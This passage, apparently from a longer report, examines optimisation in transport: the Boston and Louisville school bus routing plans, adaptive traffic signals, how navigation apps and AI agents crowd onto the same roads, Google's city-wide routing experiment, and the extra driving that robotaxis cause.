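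Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, thought that the algorithm had exposed existing privilege, according to EPIC's *Joi Ito on AI and Real World Fairness* (2018). White children had long had fewer early starts, and officials now had to defend a choice about who should start early. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts drew a different lesson. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that Crockford proposed an article urging policymakers to be more thoughtful and democratic when they use algorithms to change policies that affect residents.

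The facts support both lessons. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that when a change hurts people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture". But the parents also knew about work shifts and childcare bills, which a count of early starts does not include. Withdrawing the plan also had drawbacks, because nearly three-quarters of older pupils still started before 8:00 and the racial gap among younger pupils remained.

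### Louisville's plan for fewer drivers

The Boston project attracted other districts. Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, was soon in talks with almost 30 of them, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. The company later traded as AlphaRoute, led by John Hanlon, a former chief operating officer of Boston's schools. In June 2021, Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, Kentucky, hired the company without competitive bidding. The contracts eventually totaled $858,167.

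Most of the evidence about what followed comes from the district's official review, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. The reviewers used GPS records and 101 interviews, but district staff had kept few written notes, so parts of the account rely on memory.

The district ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes, and staff expected to have only about 550 drivers for the next one. A new school choice plan would let pupils in west Louisville choose between a school near home and one further away, while current pupils could stay at their schools. Staff and AlphaRoute estimated that the choice plan would require another 100 to 125 routes. AlphaRoute's plan used 567 buses, about a third fewer than the district would have needed under its old system.

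To reuse buses more often, the district replaced its two main start times with three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, and gave some schools times in between. It had asked AlphaRoute for later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. According to its notes, AlphaRoute prioritized using fewer buses and treated crowding and ride length only as constraints. Despite the request for later starts, 22 middle and high schools started at 7:40.

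AlphaRoute also changed the assumptions about how long everything would take:

| Planning assumption | District's first answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next trip | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
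| Arrival before the afternoon bell | 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |

For a bus that picks up 48 pupils at 12 stops, the district's figures allow 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, and AlphaRoute's allow 10. If the district was right, the bus falls 10 minutes behind on every trip. With a five-minute margin and no other spare time, it reaches its first school 5 minutes late, its second 15 and its third 25. The district had put question marks after its own boarding times, so it apparently did not know the true figures either.

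### The first day of term

AlphaRoute delivered the final routes around 17 July 2023, and term began on 9 August. Drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of the usual 12 or so, and some had to drive through unfamiliar areas. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district then cancelled school for a week.

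The GPS records show that delays built up through the morning. At schools that started at 7:40, 45 per cent of recorded arrivals came after the bell, compared with 74 per cent at schools that started at 8:40 and more than 80 per cent at those that started at 9:40. In the afternoon, 16 per cent of recorded arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of these records may be wrong because the district had not properly set up the GPS boundaries around its schools, but such errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise in lateness over the morning.

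AlphaRoute blamed about 5,000 stops that the district had added without updating the travel times. Prismatic Services replied that many of the added stops corrected faults in the original plan, which had largely left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who were staying at their old schools. Its rough estimates for six kinds of correction add up to 5,018 stops, nearly all of those added, but neither the company nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each one.

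The two sides also disagreed about the delay. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), AlphaRoute said it had delivered a final product in May, but that in June the district asked for an entirely new plan based on new data. The reviewers blamed both the company and the district. They found that the district had managed the project poorly, ignored warnings and made three major changes at once. The district's leaders accepted nearly all the recommendations but objected to how the lead reviewer had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

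*AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the choice of what to optimise usually matters more than the method. That explains only part of what happened in Louisville. The reviewers pointed to Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which serves a similar number of eligible pupils over a larger area with 519 buses. The county uses three start times and plans for the number of pupils who actually ride. Louisville planned for every eligible pupil, so it used scarce buses for children who did not ride them.

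### After the buses ran again

The delays continued after school reopened. In a survey that winter, 86 per cent of principals said some pupils still arrived after lessons had begun, and they put the average at 65 pupils per school each day. In the second part of the review, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and Transportation Activities*, 26 per cent of parents said they were satisfied with the buses, while 48 per cent said they had been satisfied the year before.

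The smaller fleet also covered 45 per cent more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, although both months had 16 school days. AlphaRoute had given most buses different routes in the morning and afternoon, and had largely stopped using depots where pupils changed buses. Prismatic Services thought these changes contributed more to the increase than the new school choices did, but it did not measure the effects separately. Parents' cars also added traffic, with 79 per cent of principals reporting that more children were coming by car.

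In 2024, the district decided to stop running buses to magnet schools, which offer special programmes and take pupils from a wide area. Prismatic Services had warned that this would be inequitable. It later argued that the district would hardly have taken such a drastic step unless AlphaRoute's work was at fault, Louisville Public Media reported. That argument is weak because the driver shortage alone could explain the cut.

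Families without a car were likely to lose most. By autumn 2023, some pupils had already given up their chosen school because no bus could take them there. Nobody kept a full count, but one employee recorded 57 cases of pupils asking to change schools over transport. The district resolved some of these by finding the pupils a bus. The reviewers finished in June 2024, too early to measure how the magnet cuts affected attendance. Attendance rates alone could also miss much of the harm, because a pupil who leaves a magnet school for one nearby no longer counts as absent from the magnet school.

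### Testing, consultation and slack

Boston tried the routing program with its existing start times before it proposed new ones. Louisville planned to change start times at a few schools in August 2022, which could have served as a pilot, but dropped that plan and changed everything a year later. It also failed to check AlphaRoute's record. Cincinnati and Columbus, both within a day's drive, had already had trouble with the company's plans.

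In Boston, the people who would be worse off could see this in the published timetable, and they objected in time. The faults in Louisville's plan were harder for parents to spot, but bus staff could have found them. The district's transport director asked to join the planning team months before term began, and its leaders refused. Several days before term, they had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When staff at one school warned that some buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, central office told them, in effect, to wait and see.

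Boston's routing change cut the fleet by 7 per cent. Louisville tried to run 22 per cent fewer buses than it had routes the year before, while also serving the new school choices. Spare minutes between trips stop a delay on one trip from spreading to the next, but a program designed to minimise the number of buses tends to remove them. Boston never put its new timetable into effect, so nobody knows whether it had enough spare minutes.

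Boston was able to withdraw its new timetable by letter, more than eight months before it was due to take effect. Louisville ordered routing software from another company six days after term began, but kept the new start times. It could hardly go back to the old ones because it no longer had enough drivers to run the old schedule.

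## Traffic signals and routing optimised for the whole city, 2016 to 2026

Navigation apps fill side streets partly because they don't account for the delay that each driver causes to others. A city can include that delay when it times its traffic lights, which every driver has to obey. A navigation company can include it by spreading its users over different routes, which moves traffic towards the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time. Both approaches address the omission, but they usually still count only people in vehicles.

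### How an adaptive signal sets its green times

A conventional traffic light follows a timetable that engineers set from old traffic counts. An adaptive controller measures the queues with sensors or cameras and adjusts the green times to suit them. If *q* cars are waiting when the light turns green, *s* cars can leave each second, and *a* cars arrive each second, the queue clears after *q*/(*s* − *a*) seconds.

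Suppose a main road has 20 cars waiting when its light turns green, and a cross street has 8 when its turn comes. On both roads, a car can leave every two seconds during green and a new one arrives every ten. The main road needs 20/(0.5 − 0.1) = 50 seconds of green to clear its queue, and the cross street needs 20. A fixed timer that gives each road 35 seconds leaves six cars waiting on the main road, while the cross street stays green for 15 seconds after its queue has cleared. An adaptive controller can give the main road 50 seconds and the cross street 20, which clears both queues in the same 70 seconds.

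Cars released by one junction soon reach the next in a bunch, so the junctions have to coordinate their signals. Surtrac, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, coordinates them using ordinary optimisation. The computer at each junction groups approaching cars into bunches and treats them like jobs waiting for a machine. It searches for the order of bunches that causes the least total delay, sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars heading their way, and soon repeats the calculation with new measurements.

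### What the signal results cover

Surtrac's developers tried it at nine Pittsburgh junctions in 2012 and compared test drives from before and after. They reported that travel times fell by about 26 per cent, stops by 31 per cent and waiting time by 41 per cent, and calculated that emissions fell by 21 per cent.

Hangzhou, in eastern China, began using City Brain, a system built by the technology company Alibaba, in 2016. The software uses machine learning to detect vehicles in camera footage and adjusts the traffic lights accordingly. Alibaba reported that traffic in a trial district sped up by as much as 15 per cent. Hangzhou also fell a long way down the rankings of China's most congested cities, but it restricted new car registrations and opened metro lines during the same years, so the rankings are poor evidence of the lights' effect on congestion.

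Google's Green Light works with a city's existing signal equipment. It uses data from Maps to model how traffic passes through a junction and recommends new timings, which the city's engineers can accept or refuse. In 2023 Google said early figures indicated up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions, which are best cases, not averages. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that Seattle reversed at least one of the changes because it made traffic worse, and that engineers in Manchester ignored most of the suggestions. The software apparently did not account for bus routes or a nearby school. The article also quotes Aleksandar Stevanovic, who studies traffic control at the University of Pittsburgh, as saying that "in one hour, you can have five different goals".

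A large total saving can also be small for each driver. In the Tees Valley, in north-east England, the authorities use artificial intelligence to predict jams and adjust the lights in advance. tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb* reports their claim that drivers saved about 5,000 hours in a year at the six busiest junctions. That is about 2.3 hours per junction per day. If 20,000 vehicles a day use each junction, the average driver saves less than half a second. The system runs at 57 sites, so the total for the whole area could be larger, but these six had the most to gain.

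None of these figures includes pedestrians, who can wait longer when signals are changed to save drivers time. If pedestrians arrive at random and face a red light for *r* seconds out of every *C*, they wait *r*²/(2*C*) seconds on average. With a 60-second cycle and 15 seconds for crossing, that is 45²/120, or about 17 seconds. If a controller stretches the cycle to 90 seconds to clear a long queue of cars but keeps the crossing time at 15 seconds, the average wait rises to 75²/180, or about 31 seconds. A controller that counts vehicles instead of people also gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it.

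The figures also don't cover later growth in traffic or changes in trade along the street, and a short trial can't settle either question. Faster traffic might bring shops more customers, or it might make the street less pleasant to walk along. Monterey County in California began a longer trial in May 2026, a five-year pilot at nine signals, and has promised regular results, according to Slavic Sacramento's *В Калифорнии ИИ будет управлять светофорами* (2026). To detect induced demand, the county would also have to count cars on the surrounding roads and compare the counts with those from a similar corridor elsewhere.

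### What happens when everyone follows similar advice

Traffic lights affect travel times, but drivers still choose their routes. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) described a study of rush-hour traffic in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. The researchers found that total travel time would fall if some drivers accepted routes a few minutes longer than their best ones. Drivers increasingly followed navigation apps, which did not coordinate routes in this way.

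In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated who travels where from GPS records covering 2 to 5 per cent of registered vehicles, and requested routes for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services, one of them designed to save fuel. In each simulation, some drivers, chosen at random, followed one service while the rest found their own way. The researchers raised the share of drivers following the service, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran each step ten times with a different selection of drivers.

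In the simulations, the number of road stretches used by at least one car rose by about 1 per cent at most while few drivers used a navigation app. It began to fall once 25 to 50 per cent of drivers used one, depending on the city and the app, and when all drivers did, it was up to 14 per cent lower than with no apps. The apps suggest similar routes for similar trips, and those routes tend to follow the same fast roads. Simulations in which drivers used a mixture of competing apps gave much the same results, and two apps' routes for the same trip overlapped by 76 per cent on average.

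| City | Fall in roads used at full adoption | Share of CO₂ emitted on highways and main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% | 70–80% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% | 60–100%, depending on the service |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% | 20–70%, depending on the service |

In light traffic, the apps mostly reduced emissions, by as much as 11 per cent in Milan. In heavy traffic, the outcome depended on how much spare capacity the favoured roads had. In Florence, emissions fell until a main road with spare capacity filled up. In Rome, where the apps sent drivers to roads that were already busy, emissions fell by only about 3 per cent on average, even at the best adoption rate for each service. At high adoption rates, four of the six services led to higher emissions than using no app,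 from 0.5 per cent more with TomTom's fastest-route service to 9 per cent more with Bing. TomTom's fuel-saving service also had diminishing returns, because a route that saves fuel for one car may no longer save fuel when thousands take it.

Cornacchia and colleagues also ran the experiment on an imaginary grid of identical streets. When every car made the same trip, emissions kept falling even as drivers converged on fewer roads. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, the savings levelled off. The problem therefore comes from popular routes crossing, rather than from drivers using fewer roads. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) simulates congestion as an infection that spreads between roads. Traffic flowed better when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers followed live directions, and at 40 per cent, jams spread least relative to how fast they cleared.

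The Italian results seem to contradict the Los Angeles simulation by Bayen's group, because apps moved traffic onto highways and main roads in Italy but off the highways and onto local streets in Los Angeles. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers assumed about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles simulation, those drivers kept to the highways. In the Italian simulations, the computer multiplied the expected time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing each driver's fastest route, which scattered them over many streets. An app would therefore appear to disperse traffic in the Los Angeles simulation and concentrate it in the Italian ones. Cornacchia and colleagues got consistent results when they changed the upper limit to 3 or 7, but all three limits scatter drivers to some extent, and real drivers without apps may behave quite differently.

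They also requested routes for typical traffic, so the apps could not steer anyone around a jam as it formed. Live directions might spread drivers out more, but Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that apps and drivers reacting to each other would concentrate traffic further. If they are right that concentration would increase, people who live beside main roads lose and residents of quiet streets gain.

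A city could try to spread drivers across more routes without the companies' help. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, scored trips in 56 cities on a scale from 0 to 10. A trip scores highly if it has many routes that take at most 30 per cent longer than the fastest one and overlap very little. Tokyo scored 8.7 and Mumbai 5.3. Scores were lower near highways and ring roads, which most of the good routes use. About 12.5 per cent of the lowest-scoring trips were among the most congested, compared with 2.2 per cent of the highest-scoring ones.

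Lowering speed limits on the big roads raised the score in most cities, though not in Mumbai, and the gains were largest when the limits were halved. The researchers calculated which routes would be available but did not predict where people would drive. A slower ring road makes the residential route beside it more attractive, so lower limits could bring back the cut-through traffic that towns have been trying to stop.

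Google's researchers had earlier reported a clear benefit from its app in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), which simulated a day in Salt Lake City in December 2020. The simulation gave live directions to as many drivers as normally requested them from Google Maps and kept the rest on their usual routes. Drivers given directions saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their CO₂ emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 and 3.4 per cent.

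These savings went to the app's users. Arora and colleagues did not report whether other drivers' trips became faster or slower, so their figures cannot be compared with the Italian ones, which are averages for all cars. Traffic was light because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned, which is plausible if a modest share of drivers use the app. In the Italian simulations, heavy traffic reduced the benefit only after adoption passed a threshold.

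### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google then tested, on real streets, routing meant to benefit all drivers. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and they and their colleagues published it in *Nature Cities*. In each of ten large American cities, they picked about 100 stretches of road that regularly jammed. On treatment days, Google Maps added a penalty to those stretches when it compared routes. For example, if the usual route takes 20 minutes and an alternative takes 20.5, a one-minute penalty on the usual route puts the alternative first. The software looked for alternatives with similar travel times on similar kinds of road, and the penalties changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips.

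The penalty is a rough substitute for the delay term that drivers leave out of Wardrop's sum. If the software added that term exactly, for every road and every driver, the result would be the system optimum. Penalising known bottlenecks is much cruder, but it doesn't require calculating the best traffic pattern for a whole city.

Companies usually test a change to an app by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. On a road network this can give the wrong answer, because both groups share the same streets. Suppose a trip on a jammed main road takes 30 minutes. Google diverts one driver in ten, whose trip now takes 29 minutes, and the others now take 28 because the main road is emptier. Everybody is better off, and the average trip has fallen to 28.1 minutes, but a comparison of the two groups would suggest that the diversion adds one minute to a driver's trip.

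*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in internet traffic at Netflix. The researchers already had evidence that limiting video quality reduced congestion. But when they limited only some of the streams on a crowded network, those streams had 5 per cent more delay than the rest, as if the limit had made congestion worse. The unrestricted streams had used the capacity that the limit freed.

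Arora and Kreidieh avoided this with a *switchback experiment*, which turns a system on and off for a whole city in alternating periods and compares the results. Google Maps alternated daily between modified and normal routing for six months. Each city served as its own control, and the long run of alternating days made it unlikely that bad weather or big football matches would fall mainly on days with one type of routing.

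Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by a median of about 2 per cent, and drivers there used 0.5 to 1 per cent less fuel. Speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, and by 0.5 per cent at the busiest times. Results differed between cities, and the gain on targeted roads in Los Angeles was about 4.6 per cent, according to iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden*. The annual CO₂ savings, more than a thousand tonnes in many of the cities, are a projection, and Google did not measure them during the test, according to the same article.

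The gains are tiny for any one driver. RedState reports that the average saving was 0.25 per cent of a trip, and that the diverted drivers lost about 30 seconds each. On a 20-minute trip, the average saving is three seconds. A hundred such trips save 300 seconds, while the two diverted drivers lose 60 in total, so total travel time falls even if the average saving leaves out their losses. The article also objects that outsiders cannot check the result, because Google released its statistical code but not its traffic data. The objection is fair, although the study's design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

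The average improvement across all affected roads is good evidence that Google did not just move the jams elsewhere, though some of the receiving streets may have got slower. In Atlanta, drivers left the central highway for a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and each received a smaller increase in traffic. That helps traffic flow, but Kashner and Ross's estimates from Boston suggest that extra cars do more harm on a quiet street than on a busy one. Google's preference for similar kinds of road should have limited this harm. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds, fuel and travel times, but not noise, crashes or pollution near homes on the receiving roads.

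The experiment also could not measure induced demand, because people are unlikely to move house or give up the train for a road that is 2 per cent faster every other day. If Google made the change permanent, the faster roads might attract new drivers and lose part of the gain, a risk that iCulture also mentions. To find out, Google would have to leave the modified routing on for years in some cities and compare them with similar cities without it, and similar cities are hard to find.

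Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities had known about the test, according to iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*. RedState says Google did not tell the drivers, but iPhoned says this is unclear. Cornacchia and colleagues argue that a large experiment on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent. Telling drivers which days were treatment days might have spoiled the comparison, since some would have ignored the advice. But Google could have announced the experiment without giving the dates, and cities could have helped it choose which roads should receive the extra traffic.

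### AI agents and the same traffic warning

Google could divert a small share of drivers because it controlled the advice they all received. Coordination becomes harder if people let separate AI assistants choose their routes, particularly if the assistants run on the same model and react to a traffic report in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this in a game with two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* players choose a road, the trip takes each of them 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. Everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the players split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road.

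Fifty AI agents played a 60-round game in which they chose between two roads. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI language model, and received its own recent travel times. With no traffic report, nearly all the agents switched roads every round, so the jam moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. A report of the previous round's times on both roads reduced the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64 minutes.

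Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents used the other road, round after round, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent who switched alone would be the fourth on the emptier road and take 26.4 minutes, saving 69 minutes. The agents therefore did worse than selfish drivers, who would have reached the user equilibrium. This is also a clear case of Merton's self-defeating prediction, because the warning that the road would fill up kept the agents off it.

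People did much better with the same messages. In 12 groups of 20, they averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which kept the roads close to balanced. The researchers then put people and agents in the same groups and gave everyone the tip and the warning.

| Group of 20 | Average trip, people | Average trip, AI agents | Average trip, whole group |
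|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

As the share of agents grew, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In the groups with 10 agents, the average travel time was almost as good as in the all-human groups. But the agents' trips averaged over nine minutes longer than people's, so somebody who delegated the choice to an agent would have had a longer trip.

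The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became more likely to avoid the recommended road, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to their average trips. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average trip with the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning did not reliably help. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received the tip without the warning.

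The game is not a model of Google Maps, because today's navigation apps calculate travel times without predicting how other drivers will react to a message. Real cities also have more than two roads, and the instructions told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. But in both the game and the Italian simulations, similar decision-makers received similar information and crowded onto the same road. Varying the information in groups of 20 agents, by giving five the tip with the warning and the other 15 the travel times, cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65. Warning all 20 raised it to 95.

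## How much extra driving robotaxis cause

A *robotaxi* is a for-hire car that drives itself with no human driver on board. In August 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened the first full-time commercial service in the United States, in San Francisco. By 2026 it operated in ten large metropolitan areas. The software that drives the car relies heavily on machine learning to interpret sensor data. Deciding where empty cars go next is a separate problem that ordinary optimisation can handle.

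Robotaxis can add to traffic in two ways. They drive empty to the next pickup, a parking space or a charger, and they may lead people to travel more or to go by car instead of by bus. Researchers tried to forecast both effects before there were any robotaxis to observe.

### Life with a chauffeur

Most early forecasts relied on surveys about hypothetical cars or on models with assumed behaviour. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) used chauffeurs to simulate self-driving cars. A chauffeur, like a self-driving car, lets the owner read on the way to work, and can collect the laundry or drive home alone. In 2017 they gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. The participants used their own cars and still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. Total driving was 83 per cent higher than in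 the weeks before and after. One retiree went from 117 miles a week to 516.

Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, repeated the test with 43 households around Sacramento. Most had a chauffeur for one week, and nine had one for two. Their vehicle miles rose by 60 per cent.

| Change while households had a chauffeur | All trips | Without trips where the chauffeur was alone |
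|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles travelled | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, by all means of travel | +25% | +3% |
| Trips longer than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

The 3 per cent change is too small to distinguish from zero. People went out about as often as before, but they travelled further and more often by car. Their public transport trips fell by about 70 per cent, although only nine of the households had made any.

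The chauffeur was alone in the car for nearly half of the extra miles, mostly while driving home or going to pick somebody up. If a commuter who lives ten miles from the office sends the car home to avoid paying for parking and has it return in the evening, the car drives 40 miles a day instead of 20. If the commuter used to take the train, the household's driving rises from zero to 40 miles a day.

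Some of the increase may have come from novelty. About a third of participants said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week, and excluding trips into or out of the Sacramento region reduces the increase to 44 per cent. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, since 88 per cent had a degree, compared with 29 per cent of people in the region. But 70 per cent said they would have used a real self-driving car more, and some had skipped trips to avoid inconveniencing the driver.

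The experiments are better evidence about privately owned self-driving cars than about robotaxis, because a robotaxi passenger pays for each ride and cannot send the car home to wait. The 43 households were also too few to slow traffic. If a whole city drove 60 per cent more, congestion would discourage some of the trips.

The extra miles also brought benefits. Retired people increased their driving by 121 per cent, and several said they could now go out at night or visit places they had been afraid to drive to. One disabled participant, who had depended on public transport, cut an hour-long commute in half. Families with children, who already drove a lot and had less flexible schedules, increased their driving by only 18 per cent.

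### Cruising to avoid parking fees

A self-driving car does not have to park near its passenger, or at all. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) compared the costs of three ways such a car could avoid paying for parking in downtown San Francisco: parking for free on a distant street, going home, or cruising until its owner needed it.

Cruising costs less per hour at lower speeds, so operators have a reason to send empty cars that are only passing the time into traffic jams. Millard-Ball simulated this by having each car turn onto the slowest street at every junction, unless that street was close to gridlock. The cars gathered on the same streets without communicating. With 4,000 cars, fewer than 15 per cent of the number that park downtown at the busiest time, their speed fell below 2 kilometres an hour. An electric car costs about $0.48 an hour to run at that speed,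 while paid parking averaged $2.94 an hour. Waiting three hours would therefore cost $1.44 in a jam, compared with $8.82 in a parking space.

In this calculation, cars would cruise after 40 per cent of downtown trips, park in a free street space after 13 per cent and go home after 8 per cent. The remaining trips already had free parking. The average cost of leaving a car downtown would fall from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip.

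Millard-Ball concluded that driving to, from and within downtown would rise by 106 per cent. The three ways of avoiding fees, including cruising, add only about 8 percentage points of that, because a car stuck in a jam covers little distance. The other 98 points come from people who would start driving downtown because leaving the car there had become almost free. This part of the estimate is less certain, because it assumes that a 1 per cent fall in the price of parking raises the number of trips by about 0.3 per cent, and applies this to a 90 per cent price cut, far larger than most cities have ever tried. Other plausible values for this response give increases of between 62 and 152 per cent. The calculation also doesn't account for whether downtown streets could hold twice as much traffic, and garages might cut their prices to keep customers. Millard-Ball presents the result as an illustration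 rather than a prediction.

The argument is weaker for robotaxis, because a company that owns the cars loses money while they are stuck in traffic and can't reach the next passenger. But a fleet large enough for rush hour has spare cars at midday, and the company would still compare the cost of parking them with the cost of driving them around. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a city could remove the saving from cruising by charging $3.52 an hour for road use.

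### A mean of 6 per cent

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined such forecasts in a review published in 2026. They collected 195 estimates from 26 articles, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*. The estimates averaged a 5.95 per cent rise in VMT. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, gives averages of 5.3 per cent for shared self-driving cars and 6.9 per cent for unshared ones.

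Individual forecasts are much further apart than those two averages. The studies that Harb and colleagues reviewed in 2018 predicted increases of 4 to 90 per cent. The highest figure came from a simulation of Lisbon in which self-driving taxis carried one passenger at a time and made up half the market. Mobility Lab reports that an earlier review, from the Technical University of Vienna, put the increase at 15 to 59 per cent if many people owned self-driving cars. The 195 estimates average 7.5 per article, so many of them probably come from the same model run with different assumptions and are not independent evidence.

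A 6 per cent increase in driving would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming important junctions, according to Mattingly, quoted by Streetsblog USA. San Francisco's experience with ride-hailing supports him. An extra 5 per cent of driving there increased delay by about a third, though much of the extra driving was downtown. The same increase spread over a whole region, or over the night, would do much less harm.

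Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that the forecasts largely follow from their assumptions. The models are built on the assumption that self-driving cars make travel cheaper or less tiring, and they then produce more travel. Few of the studies use observed passengers, real prices or real occupancy. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 5.95 per cent, but a weaker reason to doubt that driving will increase, which fits what Duranton and Turner measured on highways. Riggs points instead to data from Waymo's fleet, in which the share of miles driven empty fell from about 63 to 44 per cent after 2023. Those data cover only empty driving, so they cannot show how many trips the service created.

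### Waymo's first 86 million miles in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. In May 2026, Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips. The reports divide the miles into three periods:

- Period 1: the car moves around while it waits for a request.
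- Period 2: the car drives to a passenger who has booked it.
- Period 3: the passenger is on board.

Periods 1 and 2 together make up deadheading. Over the 29 months, 53.6 per cent of miles had a passenger on board. The share rose from 36 per cent in the first month as the service grew, and it has stayed between 55 and 57 per cent since mid-2025.

Shorter drives to the pickup point account for much of the improvement. With more cars and more customers, the nearest free car is usually closer. The average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, and empty driving fell from 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8. The share of miles driven while waiting for a request went up and down with no clear trend. Rides got longer on average as Waymo expanded into suburbs and onto freeways in 2025, but this hardly changed the share of miles with a passenger.

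Waymo's cars have reasons to drive empty that human drivers don't. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) notes that the company's San Francisco cars have relied mostly on one depot, in the south-east of the service area, for charging, cleaning and repairs. A car with a range of 250 miles can run down its battery in about six hours of continuous driving, so it may go there more than once a day. The paper uses ordinary optimisation to decide whether each empty car should wait, move or recharge. It finds that a car should return to the depot when its battery is below a certain level, which depends on the district, and that cars above that level may be worth sending to busier areas.

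Their program maximises the company's profit after subtracting the cost of driving empty (deadheading). Suppose sending an empty car across town costs $2 and is expected to bring in $3 of extra profit from fares. The program sends the car, even if other drivers would pay $5 to avoid the delay it causes them. The company therefore has an incentive to limit deadheading, but its profit doesn't account for the delay to other drivers.

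Waymo's share of empty miles is close to that of ride-hailing companies. About 40 per cent of Uber's and Lyft's miles in the San Francisco region were empty in 2018, compared with 43 to 45 per cent of Waymo's in California since mid-2025. Part of this gap may come from what the companies count. Afèche and colleagues say that Waymo's empty miles include drives to charging hubs, whereas ride-hailing data do not normally include a human driver's trip home with the app switched off.

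The public versions of the reports are heavily redacted because the companies claim that much of the content is confidential. Abdelhalim had monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles in each period. These totals don't show whether the robotaxis drove their empty miles on quiet streets at night or in the centre at rush hour, which largely determines how much delay they caused.

### A projection for New York

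New York has no commercial robotaxi service, and Waymo's permit to test cars there with a safety driver expired in March 2026. In July, Open Plans, an advocacy group that campaigns for less driving, and a transport research programme at Hunter College estimated the effects of such a service in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* The report compares Waymo's cars in California with Uber, Lyft and similar cars in New York.

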